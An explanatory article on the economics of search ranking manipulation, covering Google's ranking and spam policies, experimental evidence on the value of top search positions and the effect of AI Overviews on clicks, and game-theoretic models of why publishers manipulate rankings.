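# Search ranking manipulation: its economic incentives, the history of search engine optimisation, and what it suggests for AI search

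## What is search ranking, and who tries to influence it?

A search engine is a program that finds web pages and lists them in answer to a query, the words a person types or speaks. Search ranking is the order of that list. People mostly click the results near the top, so the order largely decides which websites get visitors, and many websites depend on visitors for income. Their owners have tried to influence ranking for about as long as search engines have existed, sometimes by making better pages and sometimes by tricking the software. Search companies encourage some of these methods and penalise the rest. Google, which handles most of the world's searches, publishes detailed rules on which methods it allows.

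### From web page to search result

Google divides its search engine's work into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. Crawling means finding pages. Nobody keeps a central register of the web, so Google runs automated programs called crawlers, which follow links from known pages to new ones. A site's owner can also send Google a sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages. Crawlers do not fetch every page they discover. Some owners forbid it, and some pages require a login. When crawlers fetch a page, they run its code much as a browser would, because many sites use code to load their text.

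In the indexing stage, the software analyses the page's words, title, images and videos. It groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent each group, so that searchers don't see the same article repeatedly. It also records facts that may matter later, such as the page's language and the country it serves. It stores the results in the index, a database that Google says covers hundreds of billions of pages. Google does not guarantee that it will index a page, and lists poor content as one common reason for leaving a page out.

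Serving begins when someone enters a query. The software searches the index, not the live web, for matching pages and then orders them. A ranking signal is any measurable property, such as words, links or clicks, that a search engine uses to order pages. Google says it uses hundreds of signals. Some concern the searcher more than the page, so a person in Paris who looks for bicycle repair shops gets different results from a person in Hong Kong. Google does not publish the full list of signals or their weights. It says that nobody can pay it to rank a page higher.

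Google's results page once held little more than ten blue links, according to the annual report for 2025 from its parent company, Alphabet. It now mixes several kinds of material. Organic results are unpaid results placed by the ranking algorithm. Each has a headline with a short description, known as a snippet, below it. Google takes both largely from the publisher's page, so the publisher has a good deal of say over how its result reads. Advertisements appear alongside the organic results, and advertisers commonly pay for them by the click.

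For many queries, Google also shows an AI Overview, an AI-written answer above the ordinary results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes it as key information on a topic, with links to go further. Schwartz (2026), in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*, reported that an expanded Overview pushes the core results down the page, so a publisher can hold the first organic position and still appear some way below the top of the screen. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, described an October update that put more links inside the AI-written text.

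### What each party wants

Searchers want a useful page, quickly. Publishers, meaning anyone who runs a website, from a newspaper to a plumber, want visitors. The company that runs the search engine needs advertisers to keep paying, and they won't do so for long unless searchers keep coming back. Alphabet tells investors that rival products are "literally one click away" for users, and that online advertising brought in more than 70% of its revenue in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, the category that covers Google Search brought in $63.35 billion, about half of Alphabet's total revenue, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the same quarter and that each click cost advertisers 4% more.

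These interests overlap a good deal, because if junk filled the results, searchers would leave and advertisers would follow them. They diverge over organic clicks. A publisher pays Google a fee when a searcher clicks its advertisement and nothing when a searcher clicks its organic result. Avoiding that fee is reason enough for the publisher to want a higher ranking, even before the visitor has spent anything.

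A visitor's value depends on how the publisher makes money. The simplest way is to sell something. Stanford NLP's *Spam*, a section of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, uses the query "maui golf real estate" as an example. Someone who types that is probably shopping for a house, not looking for news about housing on Hawaiian golf courses, so a seller or agent whose page comes up first reaches a buyer at the right moment without having to look for one.

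A publisher with no products to sell can earn money by showing ads on its pages. Advertisers often pay for this space through a middleman. Google is a large one, and Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists payments to partner sites for ads shown on their pages among the company's costs. It hardly matters to the publisher who the visitor is or whether they liked the article. More visits mean more ads shown, so the publisher has a stronger interest in the volume of visits than a shop does.

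Affiliate links fall between these two. They earn the publisher a commission when a visitor follows one and buys something. The publisher doesn't need stock, a warehouse or customer service, only a reader who is close to buying, so "best headphones" is a more valuable subject than the history of headphones. The technology site Android Authority, where Gangwar's article appeared, has a typical notice at the top of its pages that its affiliate links "may earn us a commission".

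Other publishers sell leads, which are the contact details of people who may become customers. A site about mortgages or injury claims can invite visitors to fill in a form, then sell their details to a lender or law firm. Businesses value leads enough that Alphabet names its ability to generate them as a main reason advertisers stay with it. A single lead in an expensive trade can be worth more than thousands of ad views, so a page about that trade may earn its publisher a lot even if few people read it.

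### Search engine optimisation and search spam

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of changing a website, or what links to it, so that it ranks higher in search results. Much of it is routine. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* recommends clear titles, readable web addresses, original text and some thought about the words readers use, since one person searches for "charcuterie" and another for "cheese board". It also lists popular habits that achieve little or nothing. Google's search engine ignores the "keywords" tag in a page's code and the order of headings, and it has no ideal word count. PageRank, Google's measure based on links, is only one of many signals it uses. Changes can take from hours to months to show up in the results, and Google suggests waiting a few weeks before judging them.

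That delay and the secrecy about weights have allowed a profession to develop. Consultants change something, watch the rankings and gradually work out which signals count. According to the Stanford NLP textbook, search companies frown on these efforts to decipher and adapt to their methods, and announce which forms they will not tolerate. Google's guide is more accepting of the milder forms.

Search spam is the kind of ranking influence that search companies do not tolerate: pages, links or other signals that someone makes to obtain a ranking they do not deserve under the search engine's rules. The textbook compares it to a tactic used in the yellow pages, the printed business directories that listed firms alphabetically. Any company could pay for larger type, or it could name itself with a long string of A's and be listed first for free. Like the string of A's, spam exploits the ordering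 rule and gives the reader no information about the firm.

People in the trade call optimisation that follows the search engine's rules white-hat SEO, and optimisation that breaks them black-hat SEO. The rules are a private company's policies, not law, so a practice can change category as soon as the company rewrites them. Most black-hat SEO is legal, though some of it, such as breaking into other people's websites to plant links, is illegal.

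Both kinds begin when people learn what a search engine rewards. Search Engine Roundtable (2021) collected remarks by Paul Haahr, a veteran Google search engineer, on how this happens with links. Early on, Google treated a link as evidence that a page was relevant or respected. Once people knew that, they had a reason to create links only for search engines. Haahr expected the same of any signal that optimisers come to understand, and thought that "intent doesn't really matter" to the process, because people repeat whatever gets rewarded. This is a persuasive account of how spam spreads, but Google's rules depend heavily on intent.

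### Where Google draws the line

Google's spam policies define spam as techniques that "deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently". Google lists well over a dozen abuses and reserves the right to act against spam that is not on the list. Some of these abuses are deceptive, such as cloaking, which means showing a search engine one page and human visitors another. Others create false signals of relevance or popularity, as when a publisher repeats a phrase until the text sounds unnatural or buys links. Google also bans mass-produced pages with little value to readers, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them. Other entries, such as malware, scams and sites that disable the browser's back button, concern harm to users more than ranking.

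Google says its automated systems find most violations and human reviewers handle some. When a reviewer penalises a site, which Google calls a manual action, the company notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration. The offending pages may rank lower or disappear from the results.

Google permits practices that are technically very similar to many of those it bans, so technique alone rarely determines whether a practice is allowed.

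| Technique | Banned | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing crawlers and visitors different things | A travel page for the crawler, a page selling discount drugs for people | A paywall, if Google can see the full text as a subscriber does |
| Text that visitors do not see at first | White words on a white background | Text behind a tab, or text for blind readers' screen-reading software |
| Paid links | Links bought to raise a page's ranking | Links tagged in the code as sponsored or not to be followed |
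| Redirects | Sending phone users to an unrelated spam site | Sending visitors to a site's new address |
| Affiliate pages | Product descriptions copied from the merchant | Original reviews, testing and price comparison |

The row on paid links is the clearest example. Google accepts that buying and selling links is a normal part of the web's economy. A sponsor may pay for a link to attract visitors, as long as a tag in the page's code stops the link from counting towards ranking. The payment and the link are the same in both columns, but Google forbids buying links to improve ranking.

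Purpose is harder to judge in what Google calls site reputation abuse and others call parasite SEO. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. A respected newspaper's pages therefore start with an advantage, and an outside company may pay the newspaper to host its pages so that they share it. Since 2024, Google has allowed sites to publish outside work only if their main reason isn't that the site's existing ranking signals will help it rank higher.

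Google illustrates the policy with invented examples. In one, a well-known business publication carries an article with links to a marketplace that sells CBD oils made from cannabis. In another, a news site starts a cooking section with affiliate links to grocery and cookware shops, and hires a freelancer who also writes for its competitors. Both are established sites that publish commercial links in work by outsiders, but Google would probably penalise only the first. The CBD article has no named author or editor, duplicates a page from the marketplace, and no menu on the site links to it. The cooking pages carry the freelancer's name, contain interviews chosen for that site, and show that the publisher takes responsibility for them.

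Google's reviewers can't see why a publisher ran an article, so they judge it by its design, quality, stated authorship and whether copies exist elsewhere. Google says that no single one of these signs is necessary or sufficient. This is reasonable, but it leaves honest publishers unsure how they will be judged. Knowing the signs also helps dishonest publishers fake them.

Publishers' complaints led the European Commission to open an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to restrain the largest technology companies, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google partly gave way. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties from 30 August no longer affect what people see when they search from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.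 A casino page on a medical site can therefore be penalised in searches from New York but not in searches from Paris. In the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) calls this a quieter technical remedy.

### AI search

In AI search, a language model, which is a program trained to produce text, reads web pages that a search system has fetched and writes an answer, usually citing some of them. Google's AI Overviews and its more conversational AI Mode work this way, as does web search in chatbots such as ChatGPT.

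Google's ordinary ranking systems choose the pages that the model reads, so Google tells site owners that ordinary SEO still applies. Marketers nonetheless have a new name, generative engine optimisation (GEO), for changing or placing web content so that AI search names or cites it. Google dismisses much of what they sell under that name. It says that special files for language models and text cut into small chunks do nothing for a page in Google Search, and that planting fake mentions of a product around the web helps less than people suppose. Google wants to discourage spam, so it would have reason to make that last claim whether or not it were true.

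Google has also brought AI answers under its existing spam rules. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* shows the old and new definitions of spam side by side. The old one covered only attempts to get content ranked highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate AI-written responses. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it introduced no new rules. Whether content counts as spam still depends on its purpose. A publisher may answer many related questions on its site, but Google treats making a separate page for every variation of a question as spam if the main aim is to influence rankings or AI answers.

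## How much is the top search position worth?

People click the first search result far more often than the second. Marketers show this with a click curve, a chart of the click-through rate at each position, which is the share of times people click a result when it appears. *Location, Location, Location* (Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith, 2011) quotes a forum user who estimated from AOL's search data that first place brings three and a half times the traffic of second. By that estimate, a page that slipped from first place to second would lose about 71% of its visitors from that search.

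A click curve can't really support that forecast, because it compares different pages. Search engines try to put the most useful page first, so searchers may click the top result mainly because of its position, or because it is the most useful, in which case many of them would have found it in second place too. Buying links to reach first place doesn't improve the page, so the publisher gains only the clicks that come from the position.

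### Moving the results at random

Isolating the effect of position requires moving a page without changing it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this in *An engine not a camera*, using a Chrome extension called Powermeter. They were interested in competition law. In 2017 the European Commission accused Google of steering shoppers towards its own price-comparison service and away from rivals, and the case depended partly on how much a change of position can affect clicks.

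Powermeter, a browser extension, ran on the computers of 85 people between September 2023 and January 2024 as they did their usual searches. For each Google or Bing search, it hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and picked a layout at random before showing it. Some searches kept the original layout as a control, and no layout added anything to the page. On Google, some layouts swapped the first organic result with the second, the first with the third, or the second with the third. The rest hid the shopping box, a panel of products for sale, alone or together with the top advertisements, and one of these also swapped the first two results.

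To keep people from noticing, the researchers showed the same layout to anyone who reloaded a page or repeated a search. They also discarded each person's first four days of clicks, in case newcomers behaved differently because they knew about the study. That and other cleaning reduced about 57,000 recorded clicks to 45,625, almost 99% of them on Google.

Because the layout was random, Google's first choice was just as good, on average, in the swapped searches as in the untouched ones, so any difference in its clicks must come from its position. Its click-through rate was 43% in first place and 24% in second. The researchers report this as a 42% loss, though the rounded rates give 44%. In third place, it lost more than half its clicks. Google's second choice lost 39% of its clicks when it dropped to third.

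Whichever result the extension put on top got the most clicks, even when Google had ranked it third. Quality mattered too, because Google's own first choice did better in the top spot than the substitutes did. So both explanations are partly right. The 42% is well below the 71% that the AOL figure implies, as one would expect if a click curve also reflects better pages. But the two numbers come from different search engines and decades, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of quality.

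Advertisements and shopping boxes made the first result worth less. The researchers studied only the 3.2% of searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, and compared pages where the extension hid the advertisements and shopping boxes with pages where it left them in place.

| Change to the results page | Share of its clicks that the first result lost |
|---|---|
| Shopping box present | 23% |
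| Advertisements and shopping box present | 44% |
| Shopping box present, and result moved down one place | 53% |
| Advertisements and shopping box present, and result moved down one place | 66% |

On these pages, the advertisements and the box together reduce visits to the top result by about as much as losing its position would. A publisher can therefore rank first and still lose nearly half its visitors because Google has changed what appears above or beside its result.

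Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also imagined a business that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it ranks first or second. If small changes to the page can reduce clicks on the first result by up to 66%, and clicks on the second by somewhat less, Google could divert about a third of the business's search traffic. That estimate is high for most websites, since the 66% comes from the few searches with a shopping box. It is more realistic for the price-comparison sites in the Commission's case.

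The researchers approached the 85 participants personally or by email, so the sample hardly represents the public. The size of the effect is still believable, because the Commission's decision reported a similar loss in Britain when a result moved down two places. The loss looked even larger on Bing, but there were too few Bing searches to measure it precisely. Position also mattered more for queries with many matching pages, though this part of the analysis was not randomised. The researchers suspect that the top results for such queries are about equally relevant, so searchers have less reason to look past the first. If so, position is worth most on the crowded subjects where most publishers compete.

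### An accident at Bing

Before Powermeter, the best evidence came from a period when Bing's rankings were unstable. *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?* (Glick, Richards and colleagues, 2014) used Bing's logs from November 2010 to January 2011, when the ranking software was fairly new. Websites traded places for reasons that seemed to have little to do with searchers, such as maintenance on some of the servers, so Glick and colleagues could observe the same site in different positions.

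They needed queries for which the best answer stayed the same while the order of the results changed. They excluded queries that attract many advertisements, follow the news or are typed to reach one particular site. They also excluded ambiguous queries such as "eclipse", which could refer to a solar eclipse, a software product or a vampire novel. That left only four: "free movies", "fun games", "phone numbers" and "sports".

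In searches for "phone numbers", two directories, phonenumber.com and whitepages.com, alternated in first place. Searchers clicked phonenumber.com 29.5% of the time when it ranked first and 16.8% when it ranked second, compared with 27.4% and 15.4% for whitepages.com. Dropping one place reduced each site's click rate by about 43–44%, almost the same drop as among Powermeter's users on Google 13 years later.

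Glick and colleagues then built a statistical model of all four queries that allowed for each site's relevance, judged from its average rank over the three months and whether it had spent more than a trivial amount of time in first place. Moving from first place to second cut the odds of a click by between one third and two thirds. In the version they considered most cautious, the fall was about 36% for "sports" and 61% for "fun games". The same drop in clicks is a larger percentage fall in odds than in click-through rate. Powermeter's drop in click-through rate from 43% to 24%, for example, is a 58% fall in odds, which is within their range.

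This study covers only four queries, chosen because they were unusual in having few advertisements, so they may not represent the searches that make publishers money. Microsoft, which owns Bing, provided the data and some of the funding. Antitrust authorities were then investigating how far search engines can steer traffic, and evidence that they can was more awkward for Google than for its smaller rival. Another concern is that clicks may have influenced the ranking. Bing's engineers said they did not, and statistical tests supported this for "phone numbers" and "sports", but there were signs that clicks influenced one site's rank for "free movies". Powermeter's randomised results make these problems less worrying.

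Glick and colleagues also asked why position has such an effect. Searchers may simply see the top result first, or they may trust the search engine to have put the best page there, even if they don't know the website. If visibility were the main cause, well-known sites should gain most from a high position, because searchers would recognise them, whereas obscure sites should gain most if trust were the main cause. The results were mixed but leaned towards trust. That would make a high ranking especially valuable to little-known publishers, who include many of those who manipulate rankings.

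### From clicks to money

A simple formula turns clicks into income:

value of a position = searches × click-through rate × profit per visit

As an invented example, suppose that people search for a phrase 30,000 times a month, and 40% of those searches lead to a click on the first result. A page in first place then gets 12,000 visits a month, and at a profit of $0.50 a visit, it earns the publisher $6,000. In second place, with Powermeter's 42% loss, it gets 6,960 visits and earns $3,480. First place is therefore worth $2,520 a month more than second, or just over $30,000 a year. Falling from first to third would cost the publisher more than $3,000 a month.

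The last term in the formula, the value of a visit, varies far more than the other two. If the publisher earned one cent per visit from display advertising, the 5,040 visits it loses by slipping to second place would be worth about $50 a month. If it averaged $5 per visit by selling accident victims' contact details to law firms, they would be worth $25,200 a month. The second business would have a much stronger incentive to hold first place, even with identical pages and traffic. Whether cheating for that place is profitable also depends on its cost and the risk of a penalty.

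The formula assumes that a visit is worth the same from any position, which turns out to be wrong in advertising. Agarwal, Hosanagar and Smith ran a field experiment on an online retailer's search advertisements, which appeared in different positions for different keywords. Lower advertisements got fewer clicks, but the people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. For specific searches, this effect was strong enough that revenue rose further down the list, while for general searches revenue fell. The top positions also cost the retailer disproportionately more, so lower ones made more profit.

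Agarwal and colleagues thought that the top advertisement attracts both buyers and people who only want information, while the people who look further down are mostly buyers. Buyers who visit several shops also seem to favour the last one.

The cost of the top position doesn't apply to organic results, since organic clicks are free, but the difference between buyers and browsers may well apply. Visitors from second place could be worth more than visitors from first, but in the example above they would have to be worth 72% more, or 86 cents each, to make up for the lost clicks. Researchers disagree about whether people who click on lower results are more or less likely to buy. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study of search advertising, by Ghose and Yang, which found that people who clicked on lower advertisements were less likely to buy. First place is probably still the most profitable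 for most organic results, but a shop that counts only clicks is likely to overestimate the advantage of being first.

### How AI Overviews change the payoff

In the best available sample, Google's AI Overviews appeared on about four in ten searches in early 2026. They could affect every term in the formula, but the evidence is clearest for their effect on the click-through rate.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran the most direct test. (This is Saharsh Agarwal, not the Ashish Agarwal of the advertising study.) They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and had them use a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 people, Google worked as usual. For 374 others, the extension removed every Overview and moved the rest of the page up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode.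 More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

PPC Land reported the figures from the paper's June revision. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made 0.37 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.62 for people whose extension had removed it. The Overview therefore cut organic clicks by 39.8%. It also raised the share of searches that ended without a visit to any outside website from 54% to 73%. On searches that didn't trigger an Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the Overviews, rather than the extension, caused the difference.

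The loss came almost entirely from Overviews at the very top of the page, where about 87% of them appear. Overviews further down had no measurable effect. Google decides where to put each Overview, so the type of question may explain part of this pattern, but the pattern fits Powermeter's finding about the top of the page.

In the April draft of the paper, the first organic result got about 23 clicks per 100 searches and the second got 9 when the Overview was removed from the top of the page. With the Overview in place, they got 12 and 4. The first result lost nearly half its clicks, and its lead over the second shrank from 14 clicks to 8. In the invented example, an Overview at the top of every search would cut the first result's visits from 12,000 to about 6,300 a month. If the second result still got 42% fewer visits than the first, the advantage of being first would fall from $2,520 to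 about $1,300.

Such a loss falls unevenly on publishers. Informational searches made up 71% of the sample and had a large loss of 0.26 clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen could not detect an effect on searches that aimed to reach a particular site or to buy something, but those groups were small and the estimates rough, so some loss is possible. Still, the searches nearest to a purchase, which tend to be the most valuable, may have kept more of their old payoff than the searches that send readers to encyclopedias and how-to sites.

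Google showed AI Overviews far more often for questions than for other queries in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which covers 55,393 trending queries sent to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions, 84% of those beginning with "how", and only 9.5% of queries that weren't questions. The rate for shopping queries was 14.6%, but there were only 158 of them, too few to say much about shops. The overall rate of 13.7% is far below the 41% that Agarwal and Sen saw. However, half of the trending queries were about sport, and short queries rarely trigger an Overview, whereas Agarwal and Sen recorded whatever their participants searched for.

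Larger studies without random assignment broadly agree. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that people who saw an Overview clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, and people who didn't see one clicked nearly twice as often (Fortune, 2025). Google complained of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The searches that trigger an Overview could indeed be ones that would have led to few clicks anyway, but Agarwal and Sen's data suggest that this matters little. In their April draft, searches from which the extension had removed an Overview produced 0.61 clicks each, and searches that never triggered one produced between 0.63 and 0.66.

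Companies that sell search marketing tools and services have their own estimates. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs put the loss for top-ranking pages at 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% in February 2026, and Seer Interactive reported a 61% fall in organic click-through rates on affected queries between June 2024 and September 2025. The experiment found a loss of nearly half for the first organic result, which lies between the two Ahrefs figures. The trend is less clear than Ahrefs suggests, because Semrush data cited by AdExchanger show that the share of searches with an Overview that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. These firms compare different periods or different queries, so their estimates are best used as a rough check on the experiment.

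#### Wikipedia and other publishers

The smallest estimate comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), which also covers the most pages. It compares about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French versions. Google launched Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not make them a default feature in Germany or France before the study period ended that December. Search engine visits to all three language versions moved together until the launch. Afterwards the English articles lost 5.45% of these visits relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French, or roughly 100 million visits a month. Xu and colleagues quote a loss of about 15% from this research, but the October 2026 version has the lower figures.

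This is much less than 39.8%, partly because the experiment measured what happens when an Overview appears, while the Wikipedia figures average over all searches, most of which didn't show one in 2024. Also, only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits had been American, they would amount to 12% to 14% of American visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also suggest that Wikipedia may be harmed less than other publishers. Reddit may even have gained, since a study they cite found more comments and more active commenters in its communities after Overviews began to appear, perhaps because Overviews link to Reddit so often.

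Few publishers have Reddit's advantage. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks in their data. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a month-long study of 900 American adults, people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview. A mention in an Overview might be valuable to a company even if nobody clicks, but it is worth little to a publisher who earns money only from visits.

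Many of the cited publishers do earn money that way. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that Overviews cited. Google's own advertisements continued to appear on the same results pages, sometimes above the Overview. Agarwal and Sen saw no change in clicks on Google's advertisements, but such clicks were so rare in their data that they could easily have missed a small effect. Seer Interactive's clients, by contrast, saw click-through rates on their advertisements fall by 68% on queries with an Overview.

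Some individual publishers report much heavier losses than any of these studies found. Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%, and Stereogum, a music site that blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. Among members of Digital Content Next, a trade group for premium publishers, the median fall in visits from Google was 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. These cases show that losses can be serious, but they are weak evidence that Overviews caused them. Business Insider, for example, lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but Overviews did not exist for the first two of those years.

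#### Fewer searches, or better visits?

Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, has said that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are "higher-quality clicks" by people who are more likely to stay or buy. If that were true, a publisher might lose visits and keep most of its income. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw Overviews and people who didn't in how often they returned straight to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds, or how long they stayed. They did not measure purchases, so Google could still be right about sales, but by these measures the visits that Overviews removed seem to have been as good as the ones that remained.

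Overviews don't appear to make people search more, either. Agarwal and Sen's two main groups made about the same number of searches over the fortnight, so extra queries did not make up for the lost clicks. The group assigned to AI Mode made the fewest outside visits, 0.36 per search against 0.53 for people using Google as usual. This result is weaker evidence, because many people disliked AI Mode enough to remove the extension or find a way round it.

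Chatbots could reduce the number of Google searches. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025, during which OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT. A visit to an outside website followed 31.1% of Google queries and 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. The two rates are not quite comparable, since many people use ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting a letter, which would never have sent them to a website. The Google figure is consistent with an estimate by the research firm SparkToro, cited in UCLA Anderson Review, that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a website.

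Households that started using ChatGPT at first searched a little more on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Between 20 and 30 weeks after starting, they searched less, by about 39% of their earlier average, compared with households that had not yet started. People choose when to take up a new tool, so something else in their lives might explain both changes. To address this, Shi and colleagues looked at what happened after OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on 5 February 2025. They found no overall change in conventional searches, but a fall of about 36% among households that had searched relatively little before.

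ChatGPT sends a larger share of its outbound visitors to reference works, software tools, academic sites and sites for programmers than Google does, and a smaller share to sites funded by advertising.

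## Why do publishers manipulate rankings even when it leaves them worse off?

Only one page can rank first. If every publisher that wants the top place buys links, the links largely cancel out, so the order stays much the same and everyone has spent money. They would all be better off if none of them bought links. But each publisher does better by manipulating than by holding back, whatever the others do, so they all manipulate. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing, although they would both do better if both kept quiet.

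### A game between two sites

Suppose two equally good sites compete for one search. First place earns 10 a month, second place earns 5, and manipulation costs 2 a month. A site that manipulates ranks above one that doesn't. If both manipulate, or neither does, the order is random and each site earns an average of 7.5 a month before any manipulation costs. The table shows one site's earnings.

| | Rival stays honest | Rival manipulates |
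|---|---|---|
| Site stays honest | 7.5 | 5 |
| Site manipulates | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7.5 − 2 = 5.5 |

Manipulation raises the site's earnings from 7.5 to 8 if its rival is honest, and from 5 to 5.5 if its rival also manipulates. Both owners therefore manipulate and earn 5.5 each, although they would have earned 7.5 each by staying honest. They could promise each other to stop, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and buying links in secret is easy.

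The same reasoning works for any numbers. If first place pays F, second place pays S and manipulation costs c, then manipulating is better

- against an honest rival, if F − c > (F + S)/2
- against a manipulating rival, if (F + S)/2 − c > S

Both conditions simplify to c < (F − S)/2, so a site gains from manipulating whenever it costs less than half the difference in value between first and second place. The limit is half because manipulation raises a site's chance of first place by 50 percentage points: from 50% to 100% against an honest rival, and from zero to 50% against a rival that also manipulates.

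In the invented example from the previous section, first place was worth $2,520 a month more than second, so manipulation would be profitable if it cost less than $1,260 a month. The limit would be $12,600 for the publisher that sells accident victims' details and about $25 for the one that earns a cent per visit. An AI Overview at the top of every search would roughly halve these limits.

A search company that makes manipulation only slightly more expensive may make publishers spend more on it without stopping them. If the cost in the game rises from 2 to 2.4, both sites still manipulate, and each ends up with 5.1. Once the cost passes 2.5, both stop and earn 7.5 again.

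The game changes if one site is better and loses first place only when its rival alone manipulates. The weaker site can then earn 8 instead of 5 by manipulating. The leader's best reply is to manipulate too, which restores its lead and gives it 8 instead of 5. The weaker site now gains nothing from manipulating, so it stops. The leader can then stop too, but that gives the weaker site a reason to start again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In equilibrium, both sites choose at random, with the leader manipulating 60% of the time and the weaker site 40%. On average, the leader earns 8 and the weaker site 5. The leader loses 2, the full cost of manipulation, only because its rival might manipulate, and the rival gains nothing.

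Berman and Katona (2010), in *The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Rankings*, found that the contest between sites for rankings is equivalent to an all-pay auction, in which losing bidders also pay their bids. Better sites start with an advantage, and the search engine's errors in judging pages make the outcome partly random.

### The risk of being caught

So far the manipulators have faced no penalty. Suppose now that the page in the earlier example pays $3,000, once, to move from second place to first, and that the search company has a 25% chance of catching it each month. If the publisher keeps the income from the month in which it is caught, the scheme lasts 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 months on average. It brings in 4 × $2,520 = $10,080, which leaves $7,080 after the cost. The search company then removes the site from its results, and the publisher loses whatever the site was worth:

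expected gain = monthly gain ÷ monthly chance of being caught − cost − value of the site lost

| Value of the site | Expected gain | Monthly chance of being caught at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $6,980 | 81% |
| $10,000 | −$2,920 | 19% |
| $100,000 | −$92,920 | 2.4% |

The owner of a $100,000 site has good reason to stay honest even if the search company catches only one manipulator in forty each month, but the company would have to catch about four in five to deter the owner of a $100 site. Temporary removal can also deter an established publisher. A page that already earned $3,480 a month in second place would lose the whole $7,080 in just over two months without visitors.

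The figures probably understate how attractive a disposable site is. A site with nothing to offer wouldn't rank second if it were honest, so its gain from reaching first place would be closer to the full $6,000 a month, or $21,000 over four months after subtracting the cost. Its owner can also run many sites at once and start a new one the day after losing an old one. On the other hand, a new site may take months to rank, and prompt detection would greatly reduce the profit. If the search company always acted before the month's income arrived, the scheme would bring in three months' gain on average instead of four, and the profit would fall from $7,080 to $4,560.

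Penalties should therefore leave most manipulation to people with little to lose. One attraction of paying a newspaper to host pages is that these people can borrow its stronger reputation, while much of the risk falls on the newspaper. A company that hires an SEO contractor can face a similar problem. Google penalised the American retailer JCPenney after its pages shot up the results in the 2010 holiday season, and JCPenney blamed its contractor and dismissed it. The contractor had put one client at risk, far less than JCPenney stood to lose if it dropped in the rankings for words like "dresses" and "furniture".

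Honest publishers have a reason to welcome penalties that could also fall on them. In the two-site game, if the expected penalty adds more than 0.5 a month to the manipulation cost of 2, neither site manipulates and both earn 7.5 again.

### Ranking as a contest between authors

The two-site game covers only manipulation that does nothing for searchers. Research on search as a contest between authors has found that searchers can lose out even when every author is honest.

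Much of search technology follows the probability ranking principle, which is to list pages in order of how likely they are to satisfy the searcher. This is sensible for a fixed set of pages, but publishers rewrite their pages in response to the ranking. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) studies the equilibria of this competition, in which no publisher can gain by changing its own pages. It compares the worst equilibrium for searchers with the best result the same publishers could give them by cooperating. The ratio between the two is called the price of anarchy, and a ratio of 1 means that competition does not make searchers worse off.

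Suppose that 70% of searches are about one topic and 30% about another, and that each of two authors can write one page. If they split the topics, every searcher finds a useful page. But the author with the smaller topic gets only 30% of the searches, and could get 35% by switching to the popular one. Both authors therefore write about the popular topic, and 30% of searchers find nothing. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. The worst case is 1.5, when the popular topic has two thirds of the searches. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that no other ranking rule can guarantee a better result for two equally good authors with single-topic pages.

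Ranking by relevance does worse when some authors are better than others. For example, a generalist might be able to write a page worth 100 to searchers on taxes or 99 on pensions, while a specialist can write one worth 99 on taxes but nothing useful on pensions. If the best page always ranks first, the generalist writes about taxes and gets all of those searches, the specialist gets none, and nobody writes well about pensions. Searchers get a total value of 100, when they could have had 198 if the generalist had covered pensions and the specialist taxes. That is a ratio of 1.98, close to the worst case of 2.

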